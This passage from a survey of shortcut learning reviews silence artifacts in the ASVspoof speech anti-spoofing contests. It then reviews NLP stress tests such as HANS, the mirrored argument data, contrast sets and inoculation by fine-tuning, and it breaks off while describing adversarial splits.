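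The method takes little compute and needs no trained detector, but it is poorly suited to finding shortcuts. An artifact is a difference between bona fide and spoofed recordings, and this check compares each class only with itself across sets. If spoofed recordings had less silence than bona fide ones in all three sets, the check could miss it. Entropy also ignores the order of the samples, so moving all the silence from the start of a recording to its end would not change the result. Comparing the same entropies between the two classes would bring the method closer to an artifact audit.

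### Silence at the end of replayed speech

In 2019 the organizers split the contest into two tasks. The logical access task covered synthetic and converted speech that an attacker feeds directly into the system. The physical access task covered replay, and this time the organizers simulated the rooms and devices on a computer, which gave them far more recordings.

One of the teams, from Queen Mary University of London, included Chettri, who had helped to report the zeros. In *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019) trained the same neural network twice on the replay task, once on the first four seconds of each recording and once on the last four. The EER on the development set was 10.77% with the first four seconds and 5.98% with the last four. To look for a reason, the team listened to recordings that the second network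 had classified with confidence. They found that spoofed recordings tended to have more zero-valued samples at the end, whereas in 2017 zeros had been a sign of bona fide speech.

To test whether detectors used this cue, the team removed trailing silence from the training data, the test data or both. The table gives EERs in percent for the second network and for two simpler detectors adapted from the organizers' baselines.

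| Silence at the end | Neural network | First baseline | Second baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in training and test | 5.98 | 9.18 | 10.06 |
| Removed from test only | 19.80 | 13.27 | 15.59 |
| Removed from training only | 11.20 | 54.76 | 57.98 |
| Removed from both | 12.85 | 41.09 | 58.71 |

The network's error more than tripled, to 19.80%, when silence was removed only from the test. About half of that rise was unavoidable, because a network trained and tested without silence still had an error of 12.85%. The other half came from having learned to depend on silence. The two baselines are harder to interpret. When trained without silence, one did worse than chance on both versions of the test and the other did so on one of them, so removing the silence must have also impaired them in some other way.

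Chettri and colleagues had used the network in the contest, and their best replay entry combined it with a matching network that took the first four seconds of audio as input. They told the organizers about the silence and described the flaw in the same paper as their entry, even though it was evidence against their own score. Participants can have a motive to exploit such a cue without reporting it.

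### Silence around synthetic speech

The logical access data had a similar flaw in the opposite direction. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that bona fide recordings had much longer silences before and after the speech than most spoofed ones. They gave a small neural network only the duration of the silence at the start of each recording, and it achieved an EER of 15.1% on the test set, where guessing gives 50%.

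Its EER on the development set was much higher, at 31.1%. The organizers had put different attacks in the two sets, and most of the attacks in the test set left very little silence. Someone who checked only the development data would have underestimated the leak.

Müller and colleagues then trained stronger detectors with and without the silence:

- RawNet2, which became an official baseline for the 2021 contest, went from an EER of 3.6% to 15.5% when they trimmed the silence from its training audio.
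- An LSTM, a network that processes a recording step by step, went from 7.4% to 35.3% when they trimmed only the test audio. Trained on trimmed audio instead, it scored 27.3%.

They also gave three detectors random 2.4-second excerpts, which didn't always include the start or end of a recording. Test EERs rose from 6–8% to 19–25%, even though the recordings were untrimmed. Adding the length of the silence as an input didn't help, probably because the detectors could already infer it.

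In these experiments, one convolutional network trained on trimmed audio had an EER of 0.7% on the development set, which uses the same attacks as the training set, and 26.3% on the test set, where most attacks are new. With the silence left in, its EERs were 0.2% and 7.5%. So the network could recognize familiar attacks from the speech, and needed the silence mainly for unfamiliar ones. The new attacks were meant to measure whether detectors generalize, but part of the generalization they measured came from how synthesizers handle silence, which has little to do with how their speech sounds.

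Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference in silence to how the speech is produced. People who record a sentence leave silence at both ends because they start the microphone before speaking and stop it afterward. Text-to-speech software generates sound from written text, which doesn't specify these silences. Müller and colleagues add that developers usually trim silence from the software's training recordings, because silences of random length make training harder. Voice conversion, by contrast, starts from a real recording and keeps its pauses.

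To compare recordings of different lengths, Zhang and colleagues used the share of silence,

P = silent frames / all frames

where a frame is a slice of 10 milliseconds. Its average for bona fide speech in the 2019 data was about 0.4. Most text-to-speech attacks had clearly lower values, and the voice conversion attacks had similar ones. There were exceptions. One text-to-speech attack in the 2019 training data had as much silence as human speech, and so did the output of Tacotron2, a well-known synthesizer, in a different data set, although two 2019 attacks that also used Tacotron2 had little. The amount of silence therefore depends on how someone set up and processed the synthesizer's output, and a small change in that setup could remove the cue.

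### Hidden subsets in 2021

The 2021 organizers knew of several reports about silence by the time they analyzed their results. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how they tested the effect of silence without telling the 54 teams. They took recordings from the test data, removed the non-speech (silence, breaths and background noise between words) with an automatic speech detector, and mixed the shortened copies with the rest. Teams scored these hidden subsets like any other test items. The organizers left them out of the ranking and analyzed them afterwards.

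Unlike a stress test that a researcher writes later, this design covers every system in the contest, including those whose makers never publish their code. Teams also can't tune their systems to a test they don't know about. But the main ranking still used recordings with their silence intact. The organizers supplied no new training data, and the phone and deepfake tasks both reused spoofed speech from 2019. While the contest was still running, Müller and colleagues uploaded the scores of their network that takes only the length of the opening silence as input. It had an EER of 19.9% on the phone task and 17.4% on the deepfake task.

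The top systems on both tasks had EERs below 10% on comparable recordings that kept their silence, and above 20% on the hidden subsets. Performance dropped more for text-to-speech attacks than for voice conversion, as one would expect if the systems had learned to use the length of the silence.

Liu and colleagues then ran their four baselines on two further versions of the recordings. They removed only the pauses between words in one, and only the non-speech at the two ends in the other. These are the EERs in percent for the two baselines that did best with the silence in place:

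| Non-speech removed | Phone task, LCNN-LSTM | Phone task, RawNet2 | Deepfake task, LCNN-LSTM | Deepfake task, RawNet2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.26 | 9.50 | 12.22 | 6.22 |
| Between words | 8.82 | 7.80 | 11.16 | 4.85 |
| At both ends | 34.02 | 35.00 | 34.38 | 32.32 |
| All | 35.10 | 37.97 | 34.54 | 34.65 |

Nearly all of the increase in EERs came from trimming the ends of the recordings. Removing the pauses between words lowered the EERs slightly, even though it requires cuts in the middle of a sentence. This counters the objection that the hidden subsets would confuse any detector because cutting up a recording makes it sound unnatural.

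The replay task had a second hidden subset, with simulated replays in place of real ones. The organizers wanted to know whether cheap simulated data could give reliable estimates of performance, and found that it could not. Most of the top ten systems did worse on the simulated replays, and four were hardly better than a detector that provides no information. Three of the top five had trained with simulated room echoes. One of these improved, and the other two got worse by less than the rest of the top five. Liu and colleagues suspect that the simulation had lost traces of the real rooms and devices that had helped the detectors.

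### The share of silence as a detector

Systems did worse on hidden subsets with the silence removed. The organizers also wanted to explain a larger failure in the deepfake task, where the winning system's equal error rate (EER) rose from 0.24% on the data used for the leaderboard during the contest to 15.64% on the final test. Unlike the leaderboard data, the final test included speech from two earlier voice conversion contests, held in 2018 and 2020.

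Liu and colleagues used the share of non-speech in each recording as if it were a detector's score, with more non-speech counting as evidence of bona fide speech. They could then compare this one-number detector with the contest systems on the same combinations of sources. The table gives EERs in percent. (The figures for the winner include compressed audio, and those for non-speech do not.)

| Source of bona fide speech, against all spoofed speech | Share of non-speech | Winning system |
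|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 10.36 | 0.55 |
| Voice conversion contest, 2018 | 44.17 | 23.39 |
| Voice conversion contest, 2020 | 51.14 | 16.98 |
| All three | 37.59 | 15.63 |

Both detectors work well when the bona fide speech comes from ASVspoof 2019 and much worse when it comes from elsewhere. The share of non-speech also distinguishes the bona fide recordings of ASVspoof 2019 from those of the 2018 and 2020 contests, with EERs of 11.90% and 14.00%. The organizers suggest that detectors had partly learned to recognize the silences of one collection of recordings, and rejected real speakers whose recordings had less silence.

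The numbers fit this explanation but don't prove it. The collections also differ in speakers and recording conditions, and the winning system did worse on the 2018 speakers than on the 2020 ones, while the share of non-speech worked less well on the 2020 ones. A direct test would be to add silence to the bona fide recordings from 2018 and 2020 and check whether the winning system then accepted them.

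### When silence is fair evidence

Liu and colleagues distinguish between the length of silence and its content. The length, they write, "is a database characteristic that should not serve as a cue for detection". The content may be legitimate evidence, so a detector should not necessarily ignore silence altogether. Müller and colleagues make the same distinction. What we hear as silence is a series of small non-zero values, with faint background noise and traces of the microphone, and a speech synthesizer may not be able to imitate it perfectly.

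Zhang and colleagues give examples from the 2019 attacks. Text-to-speech audio made with WORLD, a common program for generating sound waves, lacked the faint hiss found in real pauses. Voice conversion with the same program kept the hiss and the breathing but lost small sounds such as the lips touching. Two other voice conversion attacks changed only the parts with speech and left the pauses nearly unchanged.

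The length of the silence is an unreliable cue because it can change without any change in how the speech was made. Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can fool detectors by pasting silence onto the ends of a spoofed recording. If a bank's phone system cut off the silence before every sentence, the detector would start to reject real customers. A test score based on short silences is weak evidence of how a detector would do against someone trying to get past it, because this trace is so easy to remove. That is true even if short silences are typical of synthetic speech and therefore as fair to use as any other trace of the software.

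This argument also applies to the content of the silence, though less strongly than to its length. Liu and colleagues accept that an attacker can easily cut out non-speech, along with any evidence it contained. An attacker could also paste in silence from a real recording. But faking the content requires knowing that the detector uses it and finding a suitable replacement, while length can vary by accident.

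The hidden subsets cannot separate the effect of a silence's length from that of its content, because removing a silence removes both. The replay results are weak evidence that systems were using the content. Playing and re-recording a sentence doesn't change how long its pauses are, so the organizers didn't expect length to matter there, but the top ten systems still did worse when non-speech was removed. Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by masking the silent parts, which hides their content but keeps their duration. They found that the proportion of silence matters most for detecting text-to-speech, and its content matters most for detecting voice conversion.

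Maintainers who accept the distinction can keep silence in a data set. Müller and colleagues recommend distributing it evenly between bona fide and spoofed recordings. Its length would then no longer predict the label, but a detector could still use breathing and hiss.

### What changed in ASVspoof 5

The fifth edition was the first to remove silence from the main test. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), the organizers' overview, states that they cut the non-speech at the start and end of every test recording. They also replaced the studio recordings of about 100 people with recordings that a much larger group had made on many kinds of devices. The training, development and test sets contain different speakers and different attacks.

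The organizers changed how they made the attacks, too. They divided the speakers into three groups and worked in steps:

1. A first team of contributors built text-to-speech systems from the first group of speakers, and the organizers trained their own detectors on the results.
2. A second team built new attacks from the second group. They tried them out on the organizers' detectors and adjusted the attacks until they worked better.
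3. The second team then used the adjusted attacks to imitate the third group of speakers, which produced the spoofed speech for the development and test sets.

In earlier editions, the organizers had checked only that attacks fooled speaker verification. Also testing the attacks against the organizers' own detectors should weaken any cue those detectors rely on, even one that nobody has identified. But this works only for cues the detectors have learned, and they had been trained only on the first team's attacks.

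Nicolas Müller, who led the 2021 study of leading silence, joined the work on the next data set and co-wrote a longer paper on its design, also called *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026). That paper reports about 2,000 speakers. The organizers' paper on the results, a third *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), covers 53 teams and reports that detectors did worse when attackers added distortions designed to fool them.

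The organizers repaired the test data but not the training data. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, measured eleven simple properties of each recording, such as the length of the silence at the start, and compared their distributions in bona fide and spoofed speech, which the entropy check had not done. In the 2019 data, the properties related to non-speech separated the two classes well in both the training and test sets. In ASVspoof 5, they barely separated the classes in the test set, where the organizers had trimmed the silence and evened out the volume, but in the training set the classes still differed in both silence and volume.

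As a result, a team that trains on the official data without precautions will teach its detector a cue that is useless in the test. That is better than a test that rewards the cue. But the contest's own training set will cause some of the errors the contest measures, and anyone who trains a detector on ASVspoof 5 for practical use will have the same problem unless they trim the recordings themselves.

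### The shortcut in newer detectors

Most detectors studied up to 2021 were trained only on the challenge data. Newer ones start from large models pretrained on many hours of ordinary speech. This might make them less dependent on the quirks of one data set, but two studies from 2026 found that they still use silence.

Rubio and colleagues built detectors on XLS-R, a speech model of this kind. They added four seconds of faint noise or pure silence to the start or end of recordings and measured the change in a detection cost, a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. They compared ordinary training with training that also trimmed silence at random and added echoes, background noise and the effects of phone lines. The table shows the cost on the 2019 test data before and after adding noise to the start of the spoofed recordings. The cost after adding noise is estimated from their rounded results.

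| Training | Training data | Cost, unchanged | Cost, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2019 | 0.004 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary | 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| With trimming and other changes | 2019 | 0.203 | 0.29 |
| With trimming and other changes | 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 0.261 | 0.19 |

Rubio and colleagues emphasize the relative change, which is more than sixtyfold for the first detector and small for the last two. They conclude that non-speech is the dominant shortcut, that more training data doesn't remove it if the new data has the same bias, and that trimming during training does. The first two conclusions are well supported. But as they acknowledge, the detectors trained with trimming are far less accurate on unchanged recordings than the ordinary detectors. Even with the added noise, the ordinary detectors are no worse than those trained with trimming on the same data.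 Trimming was also only one of several changes in training, so it may not explain all of the gain in stability or all of the loss in accuracy.

The amount of added noise is another reason for caution. The detector takes in about four seconds of audio at once, so adding four seconds of noise could push most of the speech out of its input. That would hurt even a detector that had never learned to use silence.

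The relative measure also exaggerates the contrast with the 2021 data, where the same intervention raised the first detector's cost by only 67%. That cost started at 0.302, so it rose by about 0.20, not much less than the rise of about 0.26 on the 2019 data.

Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, used a gentler intervention and a simpler detector. They took WavLM, another model pretrained on ordinary speech, and left it unchanged. It processes a recording in 12 successive layers, and they trained a small classifier on the output of each. They trimmed only the silence at the two ends, from the training audio, the test audio, both or neither. For one version of the classifier on the fourth layer, these were the EERs in percent on the 2019 test data:

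| | Test audio unchanged | Test audio trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on unchanged audio | 1.48 | 7.75 |
| Trained on trimmed audio | 5.37 | 5.99 |

The classifier trained on unchanged audio did 6.3 points worse when silence was removed from the test audio. Across WavLM's layers, the drop ranged from 6.3 to 19.9 points and was largest at the first layer. Nobody had fine-tuned WavLM on the contest data, so its general representation of speech must already contain information about silence, which the small classifier had learned to use. Training on trimmed audio made the classifier much less sensitive to whether the test audio contained silence. Its EER of 5.99% is still four times the original 1.48%, which gives some idea of how much silence had contributed to the original score.

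Silence also affected which layers seemed most useful for detecting fakes. Trimming it changed the ranking of the layers, mainly by moving the first two layers down. Elabid and Arar therefore recommend reporting results both with and without silence when comparing layers on the 2019 data.

They also tested the cue outside the contest, on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. In the 2019 test data, the median silence at the start of a recording was 0.77 seconds for bona fide speech and 0.05 seconds for spoofed speech. In the public recordings, spoofed speech had the longer median silence, at 0.24 seconds compared with 0.00 for bona fide speech. A classifier trained only on the lengths of the silences in the 2019 data had an EER of 19% to 23% on the contest's test set and 49% to 58% on In-the-Wild.

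Trimming the silence in both training and testing lowered the EER on In-the-Wild at most layers. In the example above, it fell from 18.3% to 15.1%, but with only 54 speakers in each class, that drop could be due to chance. Elabid and Arar tested 24 combinations of layer and classifier, and the improvement was statistically clear in 11 of them.

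## Stress tests written after publication

The ASVspoof organizers could mix hidden subsets into a contest that was still running, but researchers who suspect a shortcut usually have only a finished data set and some trained models. They therefore write a stress test. They state the suspected rule, write items where that rule gives the wrong answer, and compare a model's score on those items with its score on the original test. A model that follows the rule will do well on the original test and badly on the new items.

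### Three word-overlap rules

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that language inference models label a hypothesis true when it reuses the premise's words. They defined three versions of this rule, each a special case of the one before, and looked for sentences where the rules give the wrong answer.

| Rule: the hypothesis is true if | Premise | False hypothesis that fits the rule |
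|---|---|---|
| all its words are in the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| it is an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Training on MultiNLI favors these rules. The training data has 2,158 items that support the broadest rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule gives the right label for about 89% of the items it applies to. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to label those as contradictions and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

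McCoy and colleagues built the test set, HANS, by writing sentence patterns and filling them with interchangeable nouns and verbs. It has 30,000 items. Each rule has five patterns where it works and five where it fails, with 1,000 items per pattern. They chose words so that any noun could plausibly go with any verb, because a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" without using the premise. They used only verbs that appear in MultiNLI at least 50 times in each construction used in the test. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

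They trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on both data sets. DAM ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN uses the sentence's grammatical structure. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap rule works | Subsequence rule works | Constituent rule works | Overlap rule fails | Subsequence rule fails | Constituent rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
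| DAM | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" nearly every time. BERT's average over HANS is 55%, which looks like guessing, but it got 97% of the items right where the rules give the correct answer and 12% where they fail. Its few successes on the latter came from particular sentence patterns. It was right 39% of the time on items like the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor", and never when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

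People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of them for failing simple checks, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers were about equally accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so the difficulty did not bias them toward one answer.

### Mirrored arguments

Task 12 of SemEval 2018 tested whether systems can follow an argument. It used data introduced in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), by Ivan Habernal and three colleagues. Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. The reason supports the claim if you assume the right warrant, but supports the opposite claim if you assume the wrong one.

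In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained BERT on this task 20 times. The best run scored 77%, close to the 80% average for untrained people, and the median was 71%. This was surprising because the items require world knowledge and the training set has only 1,210 of them.

They looked for giveaway words in the warrants, using two measures:

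coverage = items where only one warrant has the word / all items

productivity = items where the warrant with the word is right / items where only one warrant has it

The strongest single-word cue was "not", with 64% coverage and 61% productivity over the whole data set. A rule that chose the warrant containing "not", and guessed at random when both or neither did, would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. On the test set alone, the productivity of "not" is only 52%, and the rule would also score about 52%. So "not" by itself explains very little of BERT's 77% accuracy. Niven and Kao found many other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and pairs such as "will not". BERT also depended less on "not" than simpler models did.

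BERT's best run with only the warrants scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao concluded that the 71% and these two gains account for all of BERT's 77%. This is weak evidence because it uses only the best runs. The median score fell from 67.5% with only the warrants to 57.4% with the reason added and 50.3% with the claim added.

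The mirrored test set is much stronger evidence. It adds a second version of each item, with the opposite claim and the opposite answer. In one item, the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. Warrant A is that other search engines do not redirect users to Google, and warrant B is that they all do.

| Version | Claim | Right warrant | Wrong warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Google is not a harmful monopoly | A | B |
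| Mirrored | Google is a harmful monopoly | B | A |

Under warrant A, people have a real choice, and the reason supports the original claim. Under warrant B, the choice is empty, and the same reason supports the mirrored claim. The rule "choose the warrant with 'not'" gets the first item right and the second wrong. As with question-only rules on the paired images in visual question answering, any other rule that looks only at the warrants has to give the same answer both times. Using the reason doesn't help either, since it doesn't change. If a cue is right in a share p of the original items, it is right in 1 − p of the mirrored ones, and its average is

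(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2

Mirroring doesn't cancel rules that combine the claim with a warrant. For example, "choose the warrant with 'not' if the claim has 'not', and the other one if it doesn't" gets both Google items right. Niven and Kao found that BERT could beat chance when they also mirrored the training data, which they attributed to cues that span the claim and the warrant. For their main test, they therefore trained on the original items and mirrored only the development and test sets. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its median to about 50%.

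"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The result shows that BERT almost always ignored the reversal of the claim, which nobody following the argument could do. But it reflects what BERT learned from this small training set, and a model trained differently might do better.

There had been earlier signs of trouble. Habernal and colleagues had added mirrored items to the training data, and their simple models then did no better than guessing. They took this as evidence that systems couldn't solve the task by looking at words or phrases. In the contest, Niven and Kao (2018) reported in *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* that their system lost relatively little accuracy when it ignored the claims, and warned that it might not be learning the intended task.

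### Ten test sets edited by hand

HANS and the mirrored arguments both required someone to suspect a particular shortcut. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a method that doesn't. An expert makes a small change to an existing test item, usually one that changes the right answer. Most of the wording stays the same, along with any cues in it, including ones nobody has noticed. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

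In one item from MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, a man is a "dissolute alcoholic" and the question is whether he is likely to drink every other night. In the edited version he "keeps very healthy habits", so the answer changes from likely to unlikely.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten data sets, and the people who edited the items had usually also created the data. For most data sets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits would take 17 to 50 hours. They didn't use models when writing the edits because they didn't want to tailor the test to one model's weaknesses. In the FEVER 2.0 contest, by contrast, people wrote items to fool existing systems.

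The table gives the score of a strong model for each data set. Most scores are accuracies in percent, and the others measure how well an answer matches the right one. Consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which the model got the original item and every edited version right.

| Data set | Task | Original test | Edited items | Drop | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Arithmetic about a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 39.0 |
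| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| UD English | Grammatical analysis | 64.7 | 46.0 | 18.7 | 17.3 |
| NLVR2 | Sentences about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| ROPES | Applying a paragraph to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Quoref | Working out who a text refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 29.9 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 59.0 |
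| MATRES | Order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 9.9 | 40.6 |
| IMDb | Positive or negative film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | For or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 78.8 |

The median drop is about 15 points. Consistency is always lower than accuracy on the edited items, partly because a model has to get every item in a contrast set right. An average contrast set in NLVR2 has about three items, so random guessing would get all of them right in only about one set in eight.

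The test of grammatical analysis used pairs of sentences that differ in one phrase. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". When it is replaced with "with great urgency", the new phrase belongs to "demanded". The model got both versions right 17.3% of the time, below the 25% expected from two independent coin flips. It tended to attach the phrase to the same word regardless of what the phrase meant.

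The edited items could also be harder. To check, the researchers answered items they had not edited themselves, from four data sets. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. Difficulty therefore explains little of the models' drop on IMDb or ROPES, but could explain almost half of the drop on Quoref.

### Unfamiliar data or a shortcut

A model can also do badly on a stress test because the items are unlike anything in its training data. In that case, the drop would be weak evidence of shortcuts. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed investigating this by training the model further on a small number of stress items, then testing it again on both the original test and new stress items.

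If a model does well on both the original test and the stress test after training on a small amount of stress-test data, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model probably has a weakness that a little more data can't fix. If the original score falls, the two data sets conflict, perhaps because one of them has its own artifacts.

They applied this to five stress tests that Aakanksha Naik and colleagues built from MultiNLI in 2018, and to one that Robin Jia and Percy Liang built in 2017 from SQuAD, a reading comprehension data set.

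| Stress test | Change to the items | Gap after further training | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Almost closed | Held |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Almost closed | Held |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Little change | Held |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change | Held |
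| Numerical reasoning | New items about quantities | Closed | Fell |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the paragraph | About 60% closed | Fell |

ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap on the word overlap and negation tests with only 100 items, whereas MultiNLI's training set has almost 4,000 times as many.

This answers only part of the objection. If training on 100 additional items fixes a failure, the model was clearly capable of handling such items, and its original training data had not prepared it for them. But the failure could have come from a learned shortcut or from simple confusion about a phrase like "and true is true", and further training could quickly fix either.

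The further training can also teach a new shortcut. Liu and colleagues doubted that ESIM had learned arithmetic from so few examples, and found that three simple rules scored over 80% on the numerical test. The hypothesis contained "more than" or "less than" in 35% of the items, and 95% of those items were neutral. On Adversarial SQuAD, the models had probably learned to ignore the last sentence of the passage. Later, *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) used 100 to 300 altered items to retrain a model that reasons about tables, which improved its scores on difficult altered items but lowered them on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) tried to refine the method for question answering, partly because of concern that models overfit to artifacts in the stress test.

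HANS guards better against the objection because it also includes items where the rules work, written with the same vocabulary and the same kind of short, artificial sentences as the items where the rules fail. If the style had merely confused the models, we would expect mistakes on both kinds. Instead, they got at least 93% right where the rules work and at most 16% right where the rules fail, and their mistakes were the ones we would expect from the imbalance in MultiNLI.

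McCoy and colleagues also retrained BERT with 30,000 new items built like those in HANS. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS. To check whether it had only memorized the patterns, they tested it on patterns left out of training. It handled several of them well, but it got every passive item wrong when the premise entailed the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors". The training data still contained passive items without entailment, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

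Some of the improvement carried over to a separate test of sentences that compare two things. The retraining raised BERT's accuracy on the short non-entailed items from 28% to 73%, but only from 26% to 33% on the long non-entailed items.

### Newer models on old and new stress tests

The old failure on HANS is easy to reproduce. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) again trained BERT on MultiNLI and got 84% accuracy on MultiNLI and 52% on HANS. The model answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the HANS items, which implies that it got about 97% of the entailed items right and 7% of the others. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) also measured 52% for BERT, but 74% for RoBERTa trained on the same data. Better pretraining therefore reduces the problem, even when the training data still supports the shortcut.

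GPT-4o did better still, scoring 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS when Min and colleagues tested it without any examples or further training. Its HANS score falls between those of the crowd workers and the linguists. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so this result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

The same study shows how a higher score can mislead. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the text. Its score rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MultiNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, which made the model answer "non-entailment" more often. This helps on HANS without any better understanding of the sentences, because the hard items are all non-entailed and a model that always answered "non-entailment" would get them all right. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource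 LLM Training* (2026) reports that its training method improved LLaMA and Qwen models on HANS, mainly on non-entailed items. Such a gain is convincing only if accuracy on the entailed items holds up.

Newer scores are less informative for the argument task. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes the SemEval data among five tasks on argument reasoning. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, averaged 0.56 out of 1 across the five, but we can't tell from that average how often it chose the right warrant. The benchmark also lists the original data instead of the mirrored version that Niven and Kao wanted to make the standard. The cues in the warrants should matter less here, though, because GPT-4.1 answered without training on the task's labeled examples.

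Some newer stress tests are already too easy for strong models. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) built pairs of nearly identical sentences in a mix of Hindi and English, in which a slur may be used as an insult or repeated by someone objecting to it. Simple classifiers scored between 68% and 93%, and got both sentences right in at most 82% of pairs. A strong language model matched the intended label on all 416 items.

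Other stress tests still cause large drops. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests models on sentences with clauses nested inside each other. Some describe plausible events, so a model can guess who did what from general knowledge, and others describe implausible ones, where it has to follow the grammar. On easy questions about very complex sentences, letting Claude reason before answering raised its accuracy by 13.7 points for plausible sentences and 48.9 for implausible ones, so reasoning made it depend much less on plausibility. On hard questions about equally complex sentences, its accuracy rose from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones. Plausibility made almost no difference on these questions, even before reasoning, so the low scores came more from trouble with the grammar than from this shortcut.

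*Caliper* (2026) replaced familiar words in two tests of causal reasoning. The average accuracy of nine leading models fell by 29.6 points on one test and 18.0 on the other, and every model did worse on both. *Caliper* attributes the drops to reliance on familiar words. But the answer to a question about causes often depends on what its nouns refer to, so replacing them can remove information that a careful person would also need. Without scores for people on the altered items, the drops are weak evidence of a shortcut.

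Passing a stress test mainly shows that a model isn't following the rule the test was built to break. If a model scores well on both halves of HANS, it isn't following the three overlap rules on sentences of that kind. It may still use cue words like those in SNLI, which HANS doesn't test. It may also have seen the items in training, because HANS has been public since 2019. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about contrast sets, which can show that a model misunderstands a task but not that it understands the task.

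Researchers can test more rules by having a language model propose them. Ravuru and Srivastava had a model write surface patterns as short programs, kept ten that predicted labels in MultiNLI, and edited items to remove each pattern without changing the right answer. The edits showed that BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, strongly predicted contradiction in the data, but neither model relied on it. The search found the known shortcuts of word overlap and negation without anyone suggesting them, but it can't find shortcuts that a short program can't express, such as a text's topic or style.

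## Adversarial splits: human attackers and automatic filters

An adversarial split builds difficulty into the benchmark itself, whereas researchers write stress tests after a benchmark is released. Its makers may ask people to write items that fool a working system, use a program to remove easy items, or make answer frequencies differ between the training and test sets. These methods can defeat shortcuts that nobody has identified. But they tie the test to the models or rules its makers were trying to beat, and critics argue that such a test measures those models' weaknesses more than the skill it is meant to measure.

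### Builders and breakers

Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, describe a shared task called Build It Break It, which borrowed its format from computer security. It had three phases:

1. Builders trained systems on ordinary data and submitted predictions on a development set.
2. Breakers studied those predictions. They then took sentences the organizers had supplied and changed each one slightly, which gave pairs of nearly identical sentences.
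3. Builders ran their systems on both sentences of every pair.

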